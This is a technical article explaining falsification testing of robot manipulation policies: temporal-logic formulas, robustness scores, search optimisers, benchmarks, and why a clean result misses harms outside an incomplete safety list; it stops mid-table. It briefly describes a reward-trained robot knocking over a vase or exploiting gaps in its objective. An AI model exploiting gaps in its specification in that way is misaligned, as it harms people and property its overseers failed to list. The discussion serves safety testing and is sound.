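# What a clean falsification result says about a robot policy when its safety specification is incomplete

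## How a falsification search tests a robot policy

A robot manipulation policy is the program, today usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's observations into movements of its arm and gripper. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), one kind of policy, the observations are camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the table". Engineers cannot tell from the network's weights whether the policy will ever swing the arm into a bystander, so they test it. In one kind of test, called falsification, engineers write safety rules as formulas, and a computer searches for a starting situation in which the policy breaks one of them.

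The method comes from the testing of cyber-physical systems, which are machines, such as cars and aircraft, in which software controls something physical. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) describes it in a form that later tools still follow.

The tests normally run in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it move, touch and fall. At each time step, the simulator passes an observation to the policy, the policy returns an action, and the simulator computes the next state. A run is one execution of the task, recorded as a sequence of states. A tester can evaluate predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "the cup is held", on each recorded state. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for manipulation policies, pairs every task with a list of formulas built from such predicates,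 and a run passes only if it satisfies every formula.

### Formulas about time

Most safety rules cover a stretch of time, but a predicate describes only a single moment. Temporal logic builds such rules from predicates using a few operators. "Always p" holds if p is true at every moment from now on. "Eventually p" holds if p is true at some moment, now or later. "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some moment and p stays true until then.

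These operators belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which in its original form describes sequences that may never end. Robot runs end, so benchmarks such as *MANIGUARD* and *SafeManip* (2026) use the version for finite runs, which De Giacomo and Vardi analysed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In this version, "always" means only until the last recorded state. If the robot puts a cup down badly and it topples a second after the recording stops, the fall does not violate any formula.

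Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to measured quantities and clock time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that each STL predicate compares a number with a threshold, and each operator can have a time window, as in "eventually, within 30 seconds".

Take an invented example, which comes from no experiment. A robot carries a paper cup of hot coffee to a table, and its engineers have written four formulas ($\mathbf{G}$ is "always", $\mathbf{F}$ is "eventually"):

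- $\varphi_1 = \mathbf{G}\,(\text{clearance} \ge 5\text{ cm})$: the arm always keeps at least 5 cm from the nearest obstacle.
- $\varphi_2 = \mathbf{G}\,(\text{speed} \le 0.5\text{ m/s})$: the gripper never moves faster than half a metre per second.
- $\varphi_3 = \mathbf{G}\,(\text{held} \rightarrow \text{grip} \ge 8\text{ N})$: while the gripper holds the cup, it presses with at least 8 newtons.
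- $\varphi_4 = \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,(\text{cup on table})$: the cup stands on the table within 30 seconds.

The full specification is the conjunction $\varphi = \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \varphi_3 \wedge \varphi_4$. These four are the listed formulas, the rules that someone wrote down and checks.

### Robustness: by how much a run passes

A plain verdict of "satisfied" gives a search nothing to steer by, since a run that missed an obstacle by a millimetre gets the same verdict as one that missed it by a metre. STL therefore comes with a second reading, in which a formula gets a number, its robustness $\rho$. For a rule of the form "always $x$ at most $c$", the robustness is the smallest gap between the limit and the measured value over the whole run:

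$$\rho = \min_t \,\bigl(c - x(t)\bigr).$$

For "always $x$ at least $c$" the gap is $x(t) - c$ instead. The other operators follow the same pattern.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| always p | the smallest value of p's robustness in the time window |
| eventually p | the largest value of p's robustness in the time window |
| p and q | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| p or q | the larger of the two |
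| not p | p's robustness with its sign reversed |
| p until q | for each moment in the window, the smaller of q's robustness then and p's lowest robustness up to then; the largest of these numbers |

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. With one throttle schedule, the speed peaks at about 119.6 in that window, which gives a robustness of +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches about 120.2 at the twentieth second and the robustness is −0.21, a violation. The car also exceeds 120 under the first schedule, but the robustness stays positive because this happens shortly after the window closes.

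Abbas and colleagues state that a positive robustness value means the run satisfies the formula, a negative value means it violates the formula, and a value of zero is inconclusive. Any other run that differs from the first by less than the size of this value at every moment gets the same verdict. The car's robustness is +0.42, so every speed curve that differs from the car's by less than 0.42 throughout is also within the limit.

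Now score one run of the coffee robot. The smallest clearance was 9 cm, the top speed 0.38 m/s and the weakest grip on the cup 12 N, and the cup reached the table after 22 seconds. The margins of the first three formulas are in different units, so the engineers divide each by its threshold:

$$\frac{9-5}{5} = 0.8, \qquad \frac{0.5-0.38}{0.5} = 0.24, \qquad \frac{12-8}{8} = 0.5.$$

The fourth formula depends on a yes-or-no predicate. One convention scores such a predicate $+\infty$ when it is true and $-\infty$ when it is false, so $\varphi_4$ scores $+\infty$ and does not affect the minimum. (Scoring it by the time to spare, 8 seconds out of 30, would give about 0.27, which would not change the minimum either.) The robustness of the whole specification is the smallest of its formulas' scores, 0.24, so the run passes.

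In the same run, the cup tilted to 50 degrees and spilled hot coffee. No listed formula contains a predicate for tilt or liquid, so the score remains 0.24.

Dividing the margins by their thresholds was a choice that affects the search. The raw margins are 0.04 metres, 0.12 metres per second and 4 newtons, so the smallest number belongs to clearance, but after the division the smallest belongs to speed. An optimiser will therefore target the clearance rule if it uses the raw margins and the speed rule if it uses the scaled ones. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list a tool, ForeSee, that addresses this problem of scale. The verdict is the same either way, because dividing a margin by a positive number does not change its sign.

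Two more details of the scoring affect how much a positive score means. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a paper on a software library for computing robustness, point out that in discrete time the score depends only on the sampled instants, so a jolt that begins and ends between two samples does not affect it. They also show that an if-then rule can pass because its condition never occurs. In their example every request must receive a grant within five time units, and in one run the request signal never rises high enough to count as a request. The rule holds with a robustness of +1, but the run contains no evidence about how the system answers requests. The grip rule $\varphi_3$ has the same form, so a robot that never picks up the cup satisfies it, and only $\varphi_4$ detects the failure.

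### The search loop

With a number to push down, the hunt for a violation becomes an optimisation problem. Write $X_0$ for the set of permitted starting situations and $M(x_0)$ for the run that the policy produces from $x_0$. The search tries to solve

$$\min_{x_0 \in X_0} \rho\bigl(\varphi, M(x_0)\bigr)$$

and any starting situation with a negative value is a counterexample. For the coffee robot, $x_0$ might consist of the position of the cup, the position of the table and the places of the obstacles. The loop goes as follows.

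1. Choose a first starting situation from $X_0$, often at random.
2. Let the policy act from there in the simulator and record the run.
3. Compute the run's robustness. The program that does this is the monitor.
4. If the number is negative, stop and hand the starting situation to the engineers, who can replay the failure.
5. Otherwise let an optimiser propose the next starting situation in the light of the scores so far, and go back to step 2. Stop when the budget of simulations or hours ends.

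The optimiser in step 5 cannot rely on gradients, because the minima and maxima in the robustness formula put kinks in the function and the simulator provides no equation to differentiate. It can only learn the robustness at a point by running another simulation. Abbas and colleagues use a random walk that favours lower robustness. From the current situation $x$, with robustness $f(x)$, the walk proposes a new situation, $x'$. If $f(x')$ is lower, the walk moves there. If it is higher, the walk still moves there with probability $e^{-\beta (f(x') - f(x))}$, so a larger $\beta$ makes upward moves rarer. With $\beta = 10$, the walk accepts a step from 0.24 up to 0.34 about 37% of the time. These upward steps let the search escape a local minimum, where every small change raises the robustness even though a violation lies further away.

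Other methods keep the same loop but change the optimiser. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, train one neural network to predict a test's robustness before simulation, and a second to generate tests for which the first predicts a low value. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a large language model the formula, the signal names and the moment when the last run came closest to a violation, then ask it for the next input. These methods aim to run fewer simulations because, according to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, detailed simulation takes a lot of computation and violations are particularly hard to find when the controller is well trained.

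### A working instance: robot arms in Isaac Sim

In *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2023) built this loop for manipulation using Isaac Sim, a physics simulator from Nvidia. Their benchmark has eight tasks for a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm, including stacking cubes, pushing a peg into a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, opening a door and laying out a cloth. The policies are neural networks trained separately for each task by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward. They receive the states of the arm and the object directly, whereas a VLA receives camera images and an instruction.

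The group tried five training algorithms, but only PPO and TRPO produced working policies. In ordinary tests, these policies had success rates above 90% on most tasks, according to the supplementary page *RQ2*. The rates were measured across 100 trials of 300 time steps each, with random starting configurations. The lowest were 85% for the peg and 89% for the door, both with PPO.

The falsification framework then searches over the initial position of the object or target, within a fixed range for each task. It uses the RTAMT library as the monitor. The group compared three optimisers. Random search draws each configuration without using earlier scores. Nelder-Mead keeps a small cluster of configurations and repeatedly replaces the worst with one on the far side of the others. Dual annealing makes large random jumps and accepts worse scores less readily as the search proceeds.

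Each policy went through 30 falsification trials of at most 300 simulations. Dual annealing performed best overall, although random search found one more violation than dual annealing on two of the tasks with the TRPO policy. Nelder-Mead did badly, and the group suspects that it got stuck in local minima. Even policies with high success rates violated their formulas from some starting configurations. The formulas mostly measure whether the robot completes its task, but the same procedure could test a rule about clearance or speed.

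### What a clean result is

A clean result is the outcome of a falsification search that ended without finding a violation. If the search tried the starting situations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the result consists of $N$ observations:

$$\rho\bigl(\varphi, M(x_i)\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

A proof that no violation exists has to cover every situation in $X_0$, including those nobody simulated. Abbas and colleagues write the goal of such a proof as a lower bound on the robustness of all possible runs, $\inf \rho > \varepsilon > 0$. Such proofs exist for some learned controllers. One main family of methods computes all the states a system can reach, but according to Manganaris and colleagues, it needs a highly accurate model of the system, and researchers have mostly demonstrated it on small simulated problems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Falsification needs only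 a working simulator, so engineers use it on policies too complicated to prove anything about.

A search that finds a violation is much more conclusive than one that finds none. Peltomäki and Porres call the method sound but not complete, meaning that a violation it finds is real, at least in the simulator, but it can miss violations that exist. For the car with the speed limit of 120, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare results in which uniform random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, while another tool found one in every attempt, after 4.8 simulations on average. A search that finds no violation can still return the least robust run it came across, which shows a designer which margin was smallest.

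If every run in the coffee robot's search scores 0.24 or more, the result is clean, and the run with the spill is logged as a pass. That run would also pass under a proof covering every starting situation, because it satisfies all four formulas.

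## When a list of safety formulas is incomplete

The coffee robot's spill passed because it broke none of the four rules the engineers had written. To describe this kind of gap exactly, let $H$ be the set of harmful runs and $V$ the set of runs that violate at least one listed formula. Every run then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is in $H$ and whether it is in $V$.

| | Violates a listed formula (in $V$) | Violates none (outside $V$) |
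|---|---|---|
| Harmful (in $H$) | detected harm | unlisted harm |
| Harmless (outside $H$) | false alarm | correct pass |

The list is incomplete if $H \setminus V$, the set of harmful runs outside $V$, is nonempty. It is over-strict if $V \setminus H$, the set of harmless runs in $V$, is nonempty. A list can be both.

A run belongs to $H$ because of what it does to people and things, whether or not the recording shows it. For a simulated run, this means what the same motion would do with a real cup and real coffee. The monitor computes from the recording whether a run is in $V$, but no program does this for $H$, so people have to judge. They may disagree about cases such as a few drops on a saucer, and they can only estimate how much of $H$ a given list misses.

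Adding a formula can enlarge $V$ but never shrink it. A new rule therefore never increases unlisted harm and never reduces false alarms.

### False alarms

Some false alarms come from the rule itself. The coffee robot's grip rule requires at least 8 newtons. If the gripper holds the cup with 7 newtons and the cup never slips, the run violates the rule but causes no harm.

Others come from the simulator. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited what they call contact artefacts in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. These are sudden motions that start at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity explains. In one episode of the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the policy LingBot-VA puts a can into a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it, and the can flies out. The physics engine,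 PhysX, had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, which were not touching, and pushed them apart in a single step.

The group's tool replays an episode with the same recorded actions but limits the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artefact, and 21 of those 40 became successes in the replay. The error sometimes helped the policy too, since 10 of the 19 successes with an artefact became failures. Artefacts were much rarer elsewhere, occurring in 12 of 146 failures on the benchmark's other 45 tasks and in 7 of 700 episodes on two benchmarks that use a different engine, MuJoCo.

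These figures concern task success. The audit checked no safety formulas, so it gives no rate of false safety alarms, but it does show how a false alarm could arise. A rule that no object may move faster than 1 metre per second would give the episode with the flying can a robustness of $1 - 22 = -21$. A falsification search would tend to end at episodes like this one and report a violation by a policy that had placed the can correctly.

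*MANIGUARD* avoids one kind of false alarm by not counting a violation against the policy if it occurs before the arm first touches a task object. Such a rule would help on LIBERO, another benchmark, where Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of 2,000 stored starting states place objects partly inside the floor or table. The simulator then pushes these objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second with no robot contact. But as *MANIGUARD* defines the rule, a violation before first contact exempts the whole run, whatever the robot does afterwards. This did not affect its experiments, because no run had such a violation.

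### Four ways a harm escapes the list

The spill is an example of a missing formula. The simulator recorded the cup's orientation at every step, so anyone could have computed the tilt, but no formula used it. Suppose the engineers now add

$$\varphi_5 = \mathbf{G}\,(\text{tilt} \le 20^\circ).$$

In the run with the spill, the tilt reached 50 degrees, so the margin is $20 - 50 = -30$ degrees. Dividing this by the 20-degree threshold, as with the other margins, gives $-1.5$. The run's overall score drops from 0.24 to $-1.5$, and the run moves into $V$. The engineers do not have to simulate it again, because the recording already contains the angle.

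A rule can also miss the harm it was meant to prevent because its threshold or predicate does not match that harm. The grip rule sets a minimum force but no maximum. A 40-newton grip buckles the paper cup and pops off its lid, yet it scores $(40-8)/8 = 4$ on this rule, while the gentler 12-newton grip scores 0.5. The right threshold depends on the object. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a simulated measure of damage, points out that a paper cup typically deforms more easily when squeezed than when dropped. Its damage model therefore weights sustained and sudden loads separately, and a user has to set the parameters by hand for each object or part.

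Sometimes the simulator has no state for the harm. For example, a simulator that treats every object as a rigid body can't represent coffee splashing over the rim of an upright cup when the arm stops abruptly. *MANIGUARD* compares seven safety benchmarks for manipulation, itself included, and classes the physics of five as rigid. Suppose two runs with this abrupt stop have identical recordings in such a simulator, but one stands for a full cup and the other for an empty one. A formula's verdict depends only on the recording, so either both runs are in $V$ or neither is. If both are, the empty cup is a false alarm. If neither is, the full cup is unlisted harm.

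The remedy is to add the missing state. Balaji and colleagues give each object a "health" value that starts at 100 and falls when the object suffers too much force, heat, cold or liquid. For liquid, the loss at each time step is

$$d_{\text{fluid}} = \Lambda \max(c - C,\, 0),$$

where $c$ is the amount of liquid touching the object, $C$ is the amount it tolerates and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that. A laptop gets a low $C$ and a waterproof box a high one. The software works with two simulators, but the models for heat and liquid run in only one of them, OmniGibson, which supplies the necessary temperatures and fluid particles. Even there, an object has a single temperature, so a cup cannot be hot at the base and cool at the handle. Every quantity added in this way also brings thresholds that somebody can set wrongly.

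Finally, the harm may come after the run ends. Suppose the robot sets the cup down upright, with a third of its base over the edge of the table. The predicate "cup on table" is true and the run ends after 22 seconds, but ten minutes later somebody's sleeve knocks the cup to the floor. Benchmarks leave little time for delayed harm to appear. *MANIGUARD* ends a run once the goal has held for ten consecutive steps, and RoboTwin's evaluator stops as soon as the success check passes. A longer recording would show a cup toppling on its own, but it would show a person knocking the cup off only if someone also simulated that person. If the engineers thought of the hazard in advance, they could instead write a rule against the dangerous position, for instance that the whole base must lie at least 5 cm inside the edge.

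The new tilt rule detects only the original spill. In the other three cases (the crushed cup, the splash and the cup at the edge), the margin is at least +14 degrees if the cup never tilts by more than 6 degrees.

### Problems that look like incompleteness

Incompleteness is easy to confuse with three other problems, each of which needs a different repair.

A clean result can come from a weak search. If some starting position makes the arm pass 3 cm from a lamp, that run violates the clearance rule and so lies in $V$. A longer search or a better optimiser may find it. Neither can expose a run in $H \setminus V$, because the monitor reports no violation even when the search reaches that run.

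The simulator can also be inaccurate, meaning that it represents the relevant quantity but computes it wrongly. *MANIGUARD* compared simulated runs with runs on a physical Franka arm in twelve matched combinations of policy, task and condition, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs per combination. Success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated ($r = 0.91$), but violation rates showed no association ($r = 0.09$). The comparison is rough, because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones and a human operator judged the physical runs in place of the monitor, but it gives some reason to distrust simulated violation rates as forecasts of real ones. Better physics would improve those forecasts but would not help with the spill, because even a perfectly accurate tilt angle has no effect on the verdict if no formula mentions tilt.

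Some formulas hold only because their condition never arose, like the grip rule when the robot never picks up the cup. A robot that stands still usually does no harm, so its run lies outside both $H$ and $V$. The list has classified the run correctly, but the run is no evidence of safe handling. *MANIGUARD* separately counts runs in which the arm never touches a task object. Three VLAs with no training on its tasks had safe rates of 78% to 83% while completing at most 1.8% of the tasks, and between half and four-fifths of their safe runs involved no contact. The benchmark's ordering rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it, use a weak form of "until" that an idle robot satisfies. The ordinary "until" would falsely flag idleness as a violation.

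### Why the list stays incomplete

Even careful engineers can leave out something as obvious as the tilt of a coffee cup, and the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, helps explain why. A logical description of an action has to state what the action changes and also everything that it leaves alone. Moving a cup changes the cup's position, but it does not change the colour of the wall or the time on the clock. With 50 actions and 200 properties, there could be nearly 10,000 statements about what stays the same. One way to avoid writing them all is to assume by default that whatever the description does not mention stays as it was. The default for a list of safety formulas is less helpful, because whatever the formulas do not mention may change in any way.

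In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path, and they suggest a link to the frame problem. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest.

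The vase argument concerns a reward that the robot maximises, but a list of safety formulas may be used only as a test. A robot trained on the box reward has a reason to go through the vase whenever that is slightly faster. A policy that never trained on the listed formulas has no such reason to exploit their gaps. It may still break the vase through clumsiness, and the test would not register this because the list omits the vase.

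Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue more generally that any model of a complex real-world setting will be incomplete, whether handwritten or learned by a machine, because every modelling technique has practical limits. This leaves open whether a sufficiently simple setting could have a complete list of safety formulas.

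Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, doubt that a safety specification for household robots can be complete. They distinguish physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety means staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions or excessive forces, and researchers have spent decades developing methods for it, including temporal logic. Semantic safety means respecting common-sense constraints. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a space heater. Sinha and colleagues argue that a state space covering both the physics and the meaning of a scene is extremely hard to define, and that listing the long tail of semantic constraints is infeasible. They place the two kinds of safety on a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judgements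 depend more on context, and more time passes between the violation and the harm.

Both features let failures escape the coffee robot's list. Handing a cup of hot coffee to an adult is fine, but handing it to a toddler is dangerous. If the simulator represents both as the same human figure, the recordings are identical and no formula can distinguish the two cases. The blanket on the heater and the cup at the table's edge may cause damage long after the recording stops.

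The list could grow quickly because many household hazards belong to a pair of objects and to neither object alone, as with a blanket and a heater, or with bleach and ammonia, which Sinha and colleagues also mention. The 221 objects in *MANIGUARD*'s database of grasps form 24,310 pairs. Somebody would have to judge each pair, and then judge it again for different rooms and people. Rules about classes of objects, such as "nothing flammable on anything hot", shorten the work considerably, and *SafeManip* has an object ontology to supply the attributes for such rules, but somebody still has to recognize that an attribute like flammability matters.

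Sinha and colleagues use examples to argue for infeasibility. They do not measure how fast a list grows or how much harm its first hundred rules would prevent. A short list that omits many rare accidents would be incomplete, but it might well cover most of the accidents that happen in kitchens and so still be valuable.

### Ways to avoid writing the whole list

One could reverse the default and forbid every change that the task does not require. For each recorded quantity $x_j$ that the robot has no permission to change, the engineers would add

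$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(|x_j(t) - x_j(0)| \le \varepsilon_j\bigr).$$

For a robot that only has to carry one cup to one table, this is a sensible rule. If tilt is not among the permitted changes, the formula would have detected the spill even if nobody had thought of spills. But a run also violates the specification when something changes that the robot didn't cause, such as a person sitting down or the coffee cooling. Amodei and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for a trained agent, which will also resist natural changes and the actions of others if it is penalized for any departure from the initial state.

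A tidying robot cannot obey the rule, because its job is to move nearly everything in the room. It needs a list of permitted changes, which is as hard to complete as the original list. For example, books may go on the shelf unless it is wet, and the cup may go on the table but not at the edge. Broad permissions allow some harmful changes, while narrow ones cause false alarms during ordinary tidying.

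Side-effect penalties try to measure disruption in general. Many of them compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, so that the cooling coffee does not count against it. Relative reachability penalises the robot for making other states harder to reach:

$$d(s_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(b_t, s) - R(s_t, s),\, 0\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, $s_t$ is the current state, $b_t$ is the state after doing nothing, and $R(x, s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the robot can get from $x$ to $s$. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty rises even though no rule mentions vases. Moving a chair adds little to the penalty, because the robot can move it back. Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary goals. It compares how well the robot could achieve each goal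 after its action and after inaction, and penalises any difference, whether the action makes the goal easier or harder to achieve.

These measures can respond to harms that nobody listed, which no fixed set of formulas about particular objects can do. In the coffee cup example, however, they depend on the same recorded state as the formulas. If the simulator models the liquid, a spill makes the states with a full cup unreachable and incurs a penalty. Otherwise, the cup can tilt to 50 degrees and return upright without making any state unreachable, so the penalty ends at zero. Reversibility is also an imperfect proxy for harmlessness. Cracking an egg for an omelette is irreversible but is what the cook wanted, while a minor scald is harmful even though it heals.

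Even "doing nothing" needs a definition. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops acting, and the same goes for a robot holding a cup of coffee in mid-air. They add that the result can depend on how the designer represents the state, so that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing. Scale is also a problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for irreversible side effects in a small grid inspired by the puzzle game Sokoban, with a single box to push. A program can enumerate every state of that grid, but not every state of a jointed arm in a kitchen. To use a penalty in a falsification test, the engineers would also have to set one more threshold for how large a penalty counts as a violation.

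Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising a robot's influence, meaning its capacity to cause effects, whether or not it uses that capacity. For example, a cleaning robot should leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use or spill any water there. This is closer to the case of the cup at the table's edge, where the danger lies in the cup's position. The best-known measure of influence, empowerment, is the maximum information that the robot's possible actions can carry about its future state. It measures precision of control, so a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for at most one bit. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

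Language models might write the list faster than people can. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generate sets of rules for robots, called constitutions. They test these on ASIMOV, a benchmark of safety questions they also generate. Automatic amendments can raise the scores of both generated and human-written constitutions and tend to make the rules more general.

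This could help a lot with missing formulas, since a model trained on accounts of thousands of household accidents would very likely suggest tilt. But falsification still needs predicates and numbers. For a good rule such as "Do not leave hot drinks where people could knock them over", someone has to turn "hot" and "could knock over" into tests on a recorded state, which is harder for more general rules. A rigid-body simulator also cannot check a rule about spilled liquid. A high score on ASIMOV does not establish that the list is complete, because a hazard missing from both the rules and the questions does not affect the score. A model could instead judge each run directly against the written rules, without formulas, but the verdict would then depend on a learned judge. *MANIGUARD* avoids this so that anyone can reproduce its verdicts from the recorded run.

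A list of safety formulas is most likely to be nearly complete for a closed work cell, such as a fenced-off arm that moves one kind of metal part between two fixtures all day, with a gate that cuts the power when anyone opens it. The engineers know every object, and the fence removes most ways of hurting a person. The remaining hazards are mainly collision, excessive force, and dropped or misplaced parts. These all belong to physical safety in the sense of Sinha and colleagues and are visible in the state. Perhaps twenty formulas might cover almost everything that matters in such a cell. They would still miss a hairline crack in a part, which a rigid-body simulator does not represent and which may lead to a failure only months later.

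The list is nearly complete because the robot is fenced off, handles a single part and performs a fixed task. None of these limits apply to a VLA that accepts any written instruction and works in a family kitchen.

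## Why "no violation found" does not mean "safe"

A manager who concludes from a clean result that the coffee robot is safe relies on several premises that the result does not establish. As before, let $X_0$ be the set of permitted starting situations, which is the region searched, and $M(x)$ the simulated run from $x$. Let $W(x)$ be the run the physical robot would produce from $x$, and $D$ the set of situations the robot will meet in use. The manager's argument needs four premises.

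1. The search would have found a violation of a listed formula if one existed in the region searched. If $M(x) \in V$ for some $x \in X_0$, the search finds such an $x$.
2. Every harm violates a listed formula: $H \subseteq V$.
3. The simulator behaves like the world where it matters. If $W(x) \in H$, then $M(x) \in H$.
4. Deployment stays inside the region searched: $D \subseteq X_0$.

Suppose all four hold and the result is clean, but the physical robot causes harm from some situation $x$ in $D$. Then $x$ lies in $X_0$, the simulated run from $x$ is also harmful, and that run violates a listed formula, so the search would have found a violation. It found none, so no such $x$ exists and the policy is safe.

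The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. A false premise removes the reason for calling the robot safe, but it doesn't make the robot dangerous. A robot tested against an incomplete list of formulas might still never spill anything.

### How a search misses a violation

The best support for the first premise is an algorithm's record of finding violations in similar systems. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how far such a record can be trusted. They used nine simulated systems, including a cruise control, a car engine's fuel control and a chemical reactor. Each had a traditional controller and one or more neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They used four falsification algorithms to look for violations of hard safety rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Each algorithm had 30 trials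 per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial. For three of the controllers, the algorithms found a violation in the following numbers of trials.

| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel control, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, neural network (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, neural network (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

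Every algorithm missed some system that another could falsify. On the neural fuel controller, simulated annealing found no violation in about 9,000 simulations, while Nelder-Mead found one in every trial, after an average of 6.8 simulations. A team using only simulated annealing would have reported a clean result. The cruise control's violation was harder to find, and even the two algorithms that found it did so in only one trial out of 30.

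All four algorithms failed to find a violation in several learned controllers, including all three for the chemical reactor. Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification tools are not effective enough for AI controllers. That may be right, but the result would be the same for a controller that never breaks its rule. Some tools, such as Part-X, estimate how much of the region may still contain violations, but a clean result alone includes no such estimate.

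Policies with random behaviour add another difficulty, because the same starting situation can lead to different runs. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 runs of a learned driving policy in a racing game with the same settings, and no two were alike. After retraining, the policy broke the rule about staying on the track in 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, a search that simulated this situation once would have a 99% chance of recording a pass.

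### The list, the simulator and the region

The second premise is false for the coffee robot, as the spill showed, and a single harm missing from the list would make it false for any other robot. Engineers can support the premise with accident records and a systematic hazard review. It is most plausible for settings like the fenced work cell.

The third premise does not require a perfect simulator. False alarms waste the engineers' time but do not threaten the conclusion, so the simulator only has to be accurate enough not to turn a harmful real run into a harmless simulated one. Robustness helps here. Suppose that every run in the coffee robot's search scored at least 0.24. Multiplying by the thresholds turns this back into physical margins:

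$$0.24 \times 5\text{ cm} = 1.2\text{ cm}, \qquad 0.24 \times 0.5\text{ m/s} = 0.12\text{ m/s}, \qquad 0.24 \times 8\text{ N} \approx 1.9\text{ N}.$$

A real run also follows the rules on clearance, speed and grip if it starts from one of the simulated situations, differs from its simulation by less than these margins at every moment, and has the gripper holding the cup at the same moments. Engineers can check this by measuring the physical robot. However, the margins cover only the listed rules, so a cup that stays level in the simulator may still tip in reality.

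There is some evidence that the gap between simulated and physical behavior can be large. In *MANIGUARD*'s comparison, simulated violation rates did not predict physical ones. Sakano and colleagues also ran their policies on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and found that it turned more often than in simulation. In their abstract, they claim a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on the physical robot. The same difference, 27 percentage points, appears in their simulation results, where compliance with the turning rule rose from 9% to 36%. They describe the physical robot's paths but give no compliance rate, so the physical test supports the claim that navigation became smoother but not the size of the improvement.

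The fourth premise depends on what the engineers varied. For the coffee robot, they varied the positions of the cup, the table and the obstacles. They did not vary the height of the cup or how full it was, and nobody walked through the room during a run. A family that buys taller mugs is using the robot outside the conditions searched, without knowing that those limits exist. A software update causes a similar problem, because the recorded runs came from a policy that the robot no longer uses.

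Fences and operating rules can keep a robot inside its region. Another approach is to state the region in the claim. Adelard defines a safety case as a documented body of evidence that a system is adequately safe for a given application in a given environment. Under this definition, a new application or environment requires a new argument.

### More search strengthens one premise

Running more simulations or using a better optimiser makes the search more likely to find a violation of the specification, if one exists. It does not add missing formulas to the specification, correct errors in the simulator's physics, or keep the robot from encountering unfamiliar mugs.

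A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A policy has a listed flaw if it violates a listed formula from some situation in $X_0$, and an unlisted flaw if it does unlisted harm from some situation in $X_0$. Before testing, the engineers estimate a 0.30 chance of a listed flaw and a 0.20 chance of an unlisted flaw, and treat the two as independent. If a listed flaw exists, the search finds it with probability 0.95. We assume for now that the simulator is accurate and deployment stays in the region.

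A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the policy has no listed flaw, which has probability 0.70, or it has one and the search missed it, which has probability $0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.015$. After a clean result, therefore,

$$P(\text{listed flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.015}{0.015 + 0.70} \approx 0.021.$$

The chance of an unlisted flaw stays at 0.20, because such a flaw never triggers the monitor and the engineers treat the two as independent. The chance that the policy has neither flaw is

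$$P(\text{neither flaw} \mid \text{clean}) \approx 0.979 \times 0.80 \approx 0.78.$$

The search was worth running, since this chance was only $0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.56$ beforehand. But a manager who takes the 0.979 to mean "98% safe" is about 0.20 more confident than the test justifies.

| Chance that the search catches a listed flaw | Chance of a listed flaw after a clean result | Chance of neither flaw |
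|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 0.300 | 0.560 |
| 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.659 |
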